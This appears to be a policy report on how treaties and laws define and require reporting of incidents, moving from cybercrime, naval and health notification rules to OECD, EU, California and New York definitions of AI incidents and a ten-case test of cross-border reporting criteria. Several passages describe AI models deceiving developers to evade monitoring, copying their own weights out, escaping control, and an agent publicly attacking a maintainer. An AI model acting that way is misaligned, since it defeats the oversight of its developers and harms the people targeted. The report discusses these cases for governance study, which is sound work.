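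The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) reproduces a newer treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The treaty's offences against computer systems follow the Budapest text closely, including the optional requirement of serious harm. Russia, which initiated the treaty, had asked for one against extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but the adopted treaty covers hacking and fraud, among other crimes. By defining offences one at a time, states could leave out most of the content that had divided the cyber talks.

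The UN convention contains one agreed number, a four-year prison sentence. States must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The number measures punishment under national law, not harm, so a government can make an offence "serious" by raising its maximum sentence. A government that makes criticism punishable by four years in prison could ask another government for its critics' messages. The convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, and it lets the other government refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. But refusal on that second ground is optional, so two governments that both jail critics could cooperate.

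The convention is not yet in force. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification and that 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. By 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Germany, Canada, India and the Netherlands among the 2026 signatories. The United States has not signed, and the UN Treaty Collection gives 31 December 2026 as the last day for signature.

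Some states are also limiting which parts of the UN Cybercrime Convention they accept. Qatar refuses to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, and Russia plans its own reservations. In January 2026 states failed to agree on rules of procedure for the parties' future meetings, mainly because they disputed the role of outside organisations (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, which Propp regards as another opening for Russia's attempts to control information.

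The treaties have a deeper weakness when the hackers work for a state. In the hospital example, encrypting the billing system is a crime under either treaty, even if lawyers disagree about whether it violates sovereignty. Under the UN convention, a member government that refuses to extradite a suspect only because he is its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. But if he is an intelligence officer who followed orders, those prosecutors are unlikely to charge him, and a foreign court cannot overrule them.

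### Regulating specific manoeuvres

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other at sea. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in 1967. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 listed prohibited manoeuvres, so the two navies did not have to agree on which encounters were threats of force.

Ships must not "simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes, and other weapons" at passing ships of the other side, launch objects towards those ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop things dangerously near them. None of these rules depends on damage or the captain's intent, and the crews on both ships can see whether somebody has broken them.

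When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the Soviets wanted minimum distances, but the Americans would not agree to fixed figures. The agreement therefore requires a ship watching another to stay "at a distance which avoids the risk of collision". It also set up a committee to consider whether fixed distances were workable, which never produced any. The agreement worked without them because naval officers already had the international collision rules and long experience of judging distance. Officers from both navies also met every year to review incidents, away from the diplomats and mostly out of public view.

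The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union has gaps in its coverage. It applies only on the high seas, so it did not apply when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988. The American ships were inside Soviet territorial waters, where they claimed a right of passage, and the two governments settled that dispute in a separate statement in 1989. The agreement also excludes submerged submarines, and because it defines aircraft as "manned", its rules for aircraft do not cover drones. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller, an encounter those rules were not written to cover.

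### Requiring a report instead of judging fault

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It covers accidents at civilian and many military facilities that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material across a border, where the release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, but need not admit fault.

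The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report an accident if the release could have "radiological safety significance" for another state. It sets no radiation level for that term, so the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it must report it. In the autumn of 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French and other scientists traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state reported one. The levels measured in Europe were harmless, so even if a Russian plant was the source, Russia could have argued that the release had no safety significance abroad. The convention also makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

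The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, give governments more guidance. The older version required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so it did not cover SARS, a new respiratory disease, when it spread from China in 2003. The 2005 revision contains a decision procedure in Annex 2. States must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new types of human influenza, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the number of cases does not matter for these diseases. For other events, officials answer four questions, and if any two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making its assessment.

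The pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan shows how this works. On 31 December 2019 the city's health authority published a notice about 27 patients.

| Annex 2 question | What officials knew that day | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Seven of the 27 patients were severely ill, and doctors had no specific treatment | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause was unknown, and several patients had links to one market | Yes |
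| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | The authority reported no clear transmission between people, but Wuhan has an international airport | Disputed |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Governments had restricted travel during the SARS outbreak | Probably |

The first two answers were enough to require China to give notice of the outbreak, even if its officials sincerely believed that the disease did not spread between people. That was the most contested question at the time, and they got it wrong. A rule that required proof of international spread would have let China wait.

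The WHO's director-general decides separately whether an event is an international emergency, after consulting a committee of experts. The experts were divided when they first met in January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency on 30 January. The duty to notify had begun about four weeks earlier and did not depend on whether an emergency was declared.

In practice the WHO learned of the outbreak from the public notice and online reports. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although states are supposed to give an initial reply within 24 hours. The WHO could not inspect Wuhan without China's consent or penalise the delay. Governments also have a reason to answer the questions slowly, because openness can lead to travel restrictions. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the same virus in November 2021, other countries began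 to ban flights from southern Africa within days. Under the fourth question, the likelihood of such restrictions is a reason to notify the WHO, but it also gives governments a reason not to.

### What AI may lack

A ban based on purpose requires inspectors to infer the purpose from what they find. They can learn more about a laboratory's plans from several tonnes of anthrax than about AI models from the data centre that houses them. The same model can help a chemist develop a medicine or a poison, and copying it to another server creates no stockpile to count. Inspectors might learn more from training data, instructions and records of use, but companies and armed forces guard these closely. Under a complete ban, inspectors don't have to establish purpose, but monitors still have to detect the forbidden event. They can detect a large nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but computers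 running a prohibited AI system may look from outside like computers doing ordinary work.

Leaving the verdict to others requires a body able and willing to give one. The Security Council could hardly do this for AI, since the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, both have a veto. Criminal courts are not subject to that veto, but they need a defendant. The cybercrime treaties require intent, and an AI system may cause serious harm that no human intended. If a state's own officials did intend the harm, the state is as unlikely to prosecute them as it is to prosecute hackers in its intelligence services.

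Rules on manoeuvres look more promising where AI systems from two countries meet in the open, as military drones do. Each side can see how the other's system behaves, even if it does not know how much of that behaviour a human chose. But most AI conduct takes place on private servers, where a foreign government cannot observe it as it could a gun turning towards its ship.

Notification requires the least agreement about blame, and Gomez and colleagues have adapted the list of diseases that states must always report to AI. A health ministry usually hears of an outbreak from its own hospitals, but a government may learn of a failure inside an AI company only if the company reports it. An international duty to notify would therefore depend on a domestic duty on companies to report.

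## How do existing definitions of an AI incident differ?

Drafters of a duty to report AI incidents could base its trigger on an existing definition. These definitions differ mainly on whether harm must already have happened. The European Union's AI Act counts only events that have led to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a separate term for events that could lead to harm. California and New York require an injury for some events and only a heightened risk for others. As a result, the theft of a very capable AI model can count under one definition but not another.

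### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD's definitions after a review of more than 30 standards and laws. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four groups of harm count:

- injury to people's health
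- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient falls ill, this is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the mistake in time, it is a near miss, which the OECD classes as a hazard. If the patient dies, it is a serious incident. That category also covers "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure and serious harm of the other kinds. A serious incident is a "disaster" if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

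The definition of an incident is very broad. Harm includes psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a company's reputation, and "use" includes deliberate misuse. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes a woman who paid 830,000 euros to fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt with AI-generated images and videos. This was an AI incident even if the software did what the fraudsters wanted. A developer can also cause an incident before anyone uses its model, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains the model on proprietary material.

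Some of these categories depend on national law. The same training run may infringe copyright in one country and be lawful in another. Election interference is an infrastructure incident only where the government treats elections as critical infrastructure, although elsewhere it may count as harm to a community. Each government may also define "serious" for itself. The OECD intended this flexibility, which lets governments share a vocabulary without changing their laws. It would cause more trouble in a treaty, because two governments could apply the same words to the same event and disagree about whether anyone had to report it. The UN's norm on critical infrastructure has a similar weakness.

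The OECD then designed a reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible items from four existing systems, including a database of product recalls. Of these, 29 were kept, ten because they appeared in at least three of the four systems and 19 because they added useful detail. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system was related to the event.

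The OECD form makes the date, the country and the developer's name optional. This is sensible because anyone can fill it in, and a victim may not know which company built a system. But a foreign government would probably want those three details first. The severity item runs from hazard to disaster, so the form also accepts events that harmed nobody. It sets no deadline, and the OECD lets governments decide whether anyone must use it.

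### Serious incidents in the EU

The OECD aligned its definition of a serious incident with a late draft of the EU's AI Act, so the two are similar. Under Article 3(49) of the final Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or the infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

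The OECD requires an infringement of rights to be serious, but the EU does not. If a recruitment system unlawfully rejects one applicant because she is a woman, that could be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, while a government using the OECD's terms might call it an ordinary incident. The Act's infrastructure category is much narrower. Read literally, it excludes a three-day blackout if engineers restore the grid completely, though deaths or serious damage during the blackout could still qualify.

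Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems are mainly those used in sensitive fields, such as recruitment or medical care. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty was to start on 2 August 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The deadline for infrastructure may be shorter because a failure in a power grid, for example, can still be spreading, while it can take days to find out whether an AI system contributed to a death.

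This duty does not cover near misses. In the hospital example, the provider would have to report the patient's death but not the overdose that the pharmacist prevented, even though the software made the same mistake both times.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers. A second kind is loss of control of a model, which also counts only if it causes death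 or bodily injury.

The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

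The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

California's legislators agreed on numerical thresholds, which UN diplomats never did for cyber operations. The legislators had an easier task because they could decide by majority vote and their thresholds give nobody a right to use force.

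Summaries of SB 53 can mislead. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists three kinds of incident and omits deception. It also says that large developers must report incidents, but the statute requires every frontier developer to do so, whatever its revenue. Other accounts may differ because legislators changed the bill late. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the July version, under which the theft of weights counted even if it harmed nobody, loss of control counted even if it damaged only property, and deception counted without proof of increased catastrophic risk. In September the committee reported that legislators had limited some categories "to those that actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns.

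New York's legislature took a similar approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, but used a different term, "safety incident". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this included the theft or escape of a model's weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Sidhu and colleagues describe this early version as tied to critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, but it also covered warning signs of such harm.

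The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces "safety incident" with California's four kinds of critical safety incident. Both states therefore began with definitions that could cover a theft of model weights before anyone was hurt, but ended up requiring an injury for such a theft to count.

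The two states still differ on timing. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its internal conclusion. Both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

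### Comparing the definitions

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, has the loosest definition. Sidhu and colleagues quote it as covering any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system "is implicated". Editors can therefore include an event before anyone has proved that the harm occurred or that the AI system caused it. This suits a public archive that relies heavily on news reports. The same definition would be a weak basis for a legal duty to report incidents, because a company could have to report every accusation against it.

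| Definition | Actual or possible harm | Severity required | Kinds of harm | Who reports, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Actual | None | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Anyone, with no deadline |
| OECD serious incident | Actual | Death or serious harm | Same kinds | Anyone, with no deadline |
| OECD hazard | Possible | None | Same kinds | Anyone, with no deadline |
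| EU serious incident | Actual | Death or serious harm, but any infringement of the relevant rights obligations | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Providers of high-risk systems, within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California critical safety incident | Actual, except for deception by a model | Any bodily injury for theft of weights or loss of control; over 50 casualties or a billion dollars for catastrophic harm | Death, injury, property damage | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
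| New York critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Frontier developers, within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| AI Incident Database | Actual or nearly actual, and an allegation is enough | None | People, property, environment | Anyone, with no deadline |

The American laws cover far fewer kinds of harm than the other definitions. The OECD's article mentions a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail because a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a handbag thief in Louisiana. The case is an incident under the OECD's definition because it involves his rights and the money he lost, and the database could record it too. It would not be a critical safety incident under California's or New York's law, because he suffered no bodily injury and the model did nothing the laws class as catastrophic.

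### A stolen model

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a frontier model from a developer that operates in both California and New York. The developer discovers the theft on 1 March. It still has its own copy, and nobody knows of any injury or any use of the stolen weights.

| Definition | Does the theft count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Doubtful | The developer may have lost money, but the hackers caused the loss, not the development, use or malfunction of the model |
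| OECD hazard | Yes | Use of the stolen model could plausibly lead to harm |
| EU serious incident under Article 73 | Probably not | Nobody knows of any harm on the list, and the duty covers only high-risk systems |
| California, July 2025 version | Yes | Unauthorised copying was enough |
| California, as enacted | No | The theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury |
| New York, June 2025 version | Yes, with evidence | The theft must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm |
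| New York, as amended | No | Same condition as in California |
| AI Incident Database | Arguable | Editors could treat it as harm to property or as a near harm |

The EU result applies only to Article 73. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, general-purpose models have a separate reporting channel under Article 55, so their developers may have duties that Article 73 does not impose.

The outcome in California and New York would change if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server by deceiving the developer's monitoring system. That could be a critical safety incident even without an injury, provided it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In both cases a copy of the model is outside the developer's control. Legislators had some reason to treat deception more strictly, because it suggests that the developer's other safeguards may not work on that model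 either. But a criminal group with a stolen copy may also be dangerous, and neither law requires a report of the theft at this stage. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it does not require one either.

Suppose that in September somebody uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies. Because the theft has now resulted in a death, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering the connection under California's rules, or within 72 hours under New York's. The authorities then learn of the theft six months after the developer did. The developer may never report it, because the attackers ran the model on their own computers and the developer would need evidence that the stolen copy was involved. The injury condition therefore makes the duty to report depend on linking the attack to the stolen copy, even though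 the developer already knew about the theft.

But California's July wording was too broad because it covered any unauthorised access to the weights. A company might have had to report an employee who opened a file without permission. New York's repealed wording seems better than either, because it covered a theft before anyone was hurt but required evidence of greater risk. Companies and officials might still have disagreed over how much evidence was enough.

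### One incident or many

A definition may also need to specify which events count as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems, asking when an incident begins and ends, whether a repeated failure is a new incident, and how to count harm from one model that many organisations use.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same software to calculate doses. A faulty update makes it recommend too much of one drug, and three patients die in different hospitals. An engineer would count one fault, a coroner would count three deaths, and a regulator might count 200 unsafe installations. Under the EU's definition, the first death is a serious incident, so the count affects only how many reports the provider must file.

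How incidents are counted matters more when a rule has a numerical threshold. Suppose an AI agent steals $20 million from each of 60 banks without meaningful human oversight, or $1.2 billion in total. SB 53's threshold is more than $1 billion in damage from a "single incident", so the thefts exceed it only if they count as one incident. The bill's July version avoided much of this problem because it also counted damage from a single "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words, so a developer now has a stronger argument for counting each theft separately.

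The OECD's definitions allow the opposite result because they cover a "series of events". Perset and Aranda explain that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, but not which events form a series. The Tallinn Manual's test for combining small cyberattacks depends on whether they share an attacker or have coordinated attackers. That test would work for the bank thefts if one group directed the agent, but not for the hospitals, where there was no attacker.

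For accidents, it is more useful to group failures by shared cause, because one repair may prevent all the later ones. But investigators often do not know the cause at first, and they could define it too broadly. For example, if every false statement by a language model counted as the same failure, the incident would never end.

Even the end date of a single incident can be unclear. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft reporting template asks for start, end and detection dates without formally defining them. An incident might end when the provider repairs the system or when the harm stops. The theft of the weights may have no end date, since the developer cannot know whether it has recovered every copy.

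A reporting rule can avoid some of these problems if the deadline runs from the first known event and the company later adds other events that appear to have the same cause. California and New York already let developers amend a report when they learn more, but do not require it. A threshold based on total harm would need mandatory updates, because the authorities might otherwise never learn the total.

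### Sorting incidents by cause or by harm

A definition determines whether an event counts as an incident, while a taxonomy sorts the events that count. Some taxonomies sort by cause. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the AI system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault made it fail. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

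Other taxonomies sort by harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. MIT has a second taxonomy with seven risk domains and 24 subdomains.

The wrongful arrest can appear in several of these without contradiction. Under Goals, Methods and Failures, the system's goal was face recognition. An analyst might label biased training data a "potential" cause, and change the label to "known" if an investigation confirmed it. An engineer needs this description to prevent false matches. Under the CSET taxonomy, the same arrest could be a violation of human rights, which is more useful to a lawyer who wants to know what happened to the man.

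The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Classifying incidents takes a lot of work. Perset and colleagues count 70 criteria in the CSET taxonomy and 18 in Goals, Methods and Failures, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the whole database. Statistics based on one taxonomy may therefore cover only some of the recorded incidents.

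Taxonomies also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy based on the technical methods used before transformers, the network design behind most current language models, would now classify most incidents as "other". Adding new categories would solve this but make it harder to compare old incidents with recent ones.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that competing taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions. Conflicting legal definitions, they argue, cause "genuine friction" because they determine what companies must do. A database can store two labels for one event, but a developer has to decide whether to report it, and may break the law by following the wrong definition.

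The distinction is useful but not absolute. Sorting an event by harm has legal consequences in the EU, where companies have two days to report an infrastructure failure and ten to report a death. Legal definitions can also coexist to some extent if authorities accept each other's reports. California and New York may each designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's own, provided it is equivalent or stricter. This would be harder between California and the EU because neither definition is stricter overall. The EU's definition covers infringements of rights that California's omits, while California's covers deception by a model before any harm occurs.

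### Learning from incidents and forbidding acts

People who want to learn from failures also need to record failures that involved no wrongdoing. The OECD's form lets a person describe an AI system as a direct cause or a contributing factor, and includes options for human error, overreliance and deliberate misuse. The same database can therefore include a nurse who trusted a wrong dose and a criminal who planned a fraud. Recording both cases may help prevent similar ones, but a government would want to forbid only what the criminal did.

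An incident definition mainly describes a result and its link to an AI system, and does not specify who must refrain from doing what. If states agreed to forbid "AI incidents" as the OECD defines them, any state whose public hospitals used AI would break the agreement whenever the software injured a patient. Such a ban could also miss dangerous conduct. A government that trained a model to design nerve agents would cause no incident until someone was harmed, although many states would want an agreement on AI misuse to prohibit the training itself.

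The American laws separate the duty to report an incident from guilt for the incident itself. If a large developer fails to report an incident, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A developer that reports on time owes nothing under that provision, however serious the incident. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries.

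The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) combines the two purposes more closely, since incident reports are meant both to give authorities early warning and to make providers accountable. These aims can conflict, because a provider that expects a report to be used against it has a reason to call a serious incident minor, or to take longer deciding whether its system was the cause. A government would have the same reason if reporting an incident to another state counted as admitting to a prohibited act.

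## Which AI incidents should one state have to report to another?

A duty to warn another state about AI incidents would be most useful if it covered a short list of events that could harm or alarm that state and applied before anybody was hurt. Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases and concluded that existing laws are likely to miss several kinds of serious incident. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither defined an incident when announcing it.

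### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria, which they took from AI laws, incident databases and reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity. They kept eight, which an official would apply in this order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the event, and how confident is the official about that?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as some do with military AI?
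3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", which is level 4 on the severity scale?
6. Do countries have to work together to contain the event?
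7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that threatens other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries must coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means other countries need to take no action. Help with weapons, escaped model weights, loss of control, and severe harm that spreads across borders all lead to immediate escalation. A near miss leads to an alert. Officials discard an event if AI did not help cause it, if existing rules exclude it, or if it meets none of the later criteria.

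The immediate triggers don't require any harm, much like the WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. Officials would escalate the theft of a frontier model's weights as soon as they learned of it, whereas California and New York wait for an injury. A stolen model is a good fit for the conditions under which Gomez and colleagues would not require proof of harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

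### How the ten cases came out

For each case, the team asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
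| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people, including minors, without consent | Escalate | Severe harm when assessed together |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Severe harm when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Little harm, but a sign of wider risk |
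| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used the AI systems Lavender and The Gospel to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-written news | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders, irreversible harm |
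| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread across borders, irreversible harm |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear. The results for Grok and ChatGPT are less certain than they appear in the table. Neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm, because the severity scale has no good description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to add these scores. An official who applied the rules strictly would therefore not have escalated either case. Gomez and colleagues also say the espionage case met an immediate trigger, but they don't explain which one. The hackers misused the model but are not reported to have stolen it or built a weapon of mass destruction with it.

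Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and the team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, without an independent list of incidents that should have been reported to other governments. Its finding that a law "missed" an incident therefore partly reflects its own view of what should be reported. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. The team picked cases mainly from high-risk fields, so the exercise is a poor test for false alarms. False alarms matter because officials may stop reading alerts from other governments if most are trivial.

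The outcomes also don't translate directly into duties between states. Three of the five escalated cases were covert operations linked to China or Russia, and a state that runs a covert operation will not announce it. Anthropic detected the espionage, while intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns. In the espionage case, the duty to report would in practice have fallen on the United States, the developer's home country. American officials would have had to warn the victims, but they would probably have had little reason to send China the same warning.

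### Four faults in existing rules

Gomez and colleagues attribute the gaps in existing rules to four design faults. The first is that the rules require confirmed harm. This is a problem when a model is stolen, and also when a developer sees its model help somebody work on a nerve agent, because the developer may never learn what that person did next.

Another fault is that officials judge each incident separately. One fake sexual image might score level 2 or 3 for severity, but Grok's users made about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. The EU's rules for computer failures in finance, known as DORA, already require firms to combine failures that have the same root cause. A similar rule between states would stop a government from treating 60 intrusions by one faulty AI agent as 60 trivial events.

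Some thresholds are also impossible to measure in practice. To apply the clause on fundamental rights in the EU's AI Act, a company would have to list every obligation that protects those rights, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how to detect an infringement in its own data. California's limits of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage are clear, but they are so high that a cyber breach could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and not count. DORA sets measurable criteria at lower levels, including an effect on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of over 24 hours, an effect in at least two EU countries, and a cost above 100,000 euros. States could probably accept numbers like these more easily in a duty to notify than in a definition of armed attack, because an incident that met them would only have to be reported.

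The last fault is that a rule about cross-border harm doesn't suit harm without a clear beginning or end. ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users is continuous and spread over many countries, so the rule would apply either permanently or not at all. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report unusual increases, much as banks watch for a rise in fraud. Companies are not yet close to doing this. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude, so nobody can combine their figures. Governments could exchange such statistics at regular meetings, but they don't belong in an emergency channel.

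### Intent and military systems

Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria. Officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and they don't need it to decide whether other countries should know. The WHO's rules likewise require a country to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

It makes sense to leave intent out of the decision to send an alert, but the government that receives one will want to know whether the incident was deliberate. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company disrupts a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing will first ask whether Washington ordered it. A quick message from Washington that the company has lost control of its agent could prevent retaliation, but Beijing could not immediately check the claim, and an attacker could send the same message as cover. The message would be more believable if it explained how to block the agent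 and arrived before China complained.

The military exclusion is harder to defend for reporting between states. The team took it from existing rules, many of which leave armed forces out. A regulator of commercial products has good reason to exclude them, but governments worry more about each other's armed forces than about commercial AI.

The exclusion would leave incidents like one recent near miss unreported. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report from that September. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found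 it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Under the framework, officials would exclude this case because it is military. Without that exclusion, they would presumably issue an alert, since it was a near miss that revealed a fault other forces may share. But if drafters deleted the exclusion and still ignored intent, any air strike that used AI to pick its target would count as a severe event, and no army will notify its enemy of its targets. The duty for armed forces would therefore have to cover only errors and malfunctions, which would require officials to consider what the commander intended.

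### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would resume a dialogue. In Xinhua's report, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement and talked about developing and governing AI but did not mention incidents. That September, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that officials had not met again since the Geneva talks.

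On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The Chinese commentary dates the CNN report to two days earlier, but neither government has publicly connected the report and the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* on 21 September that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week.

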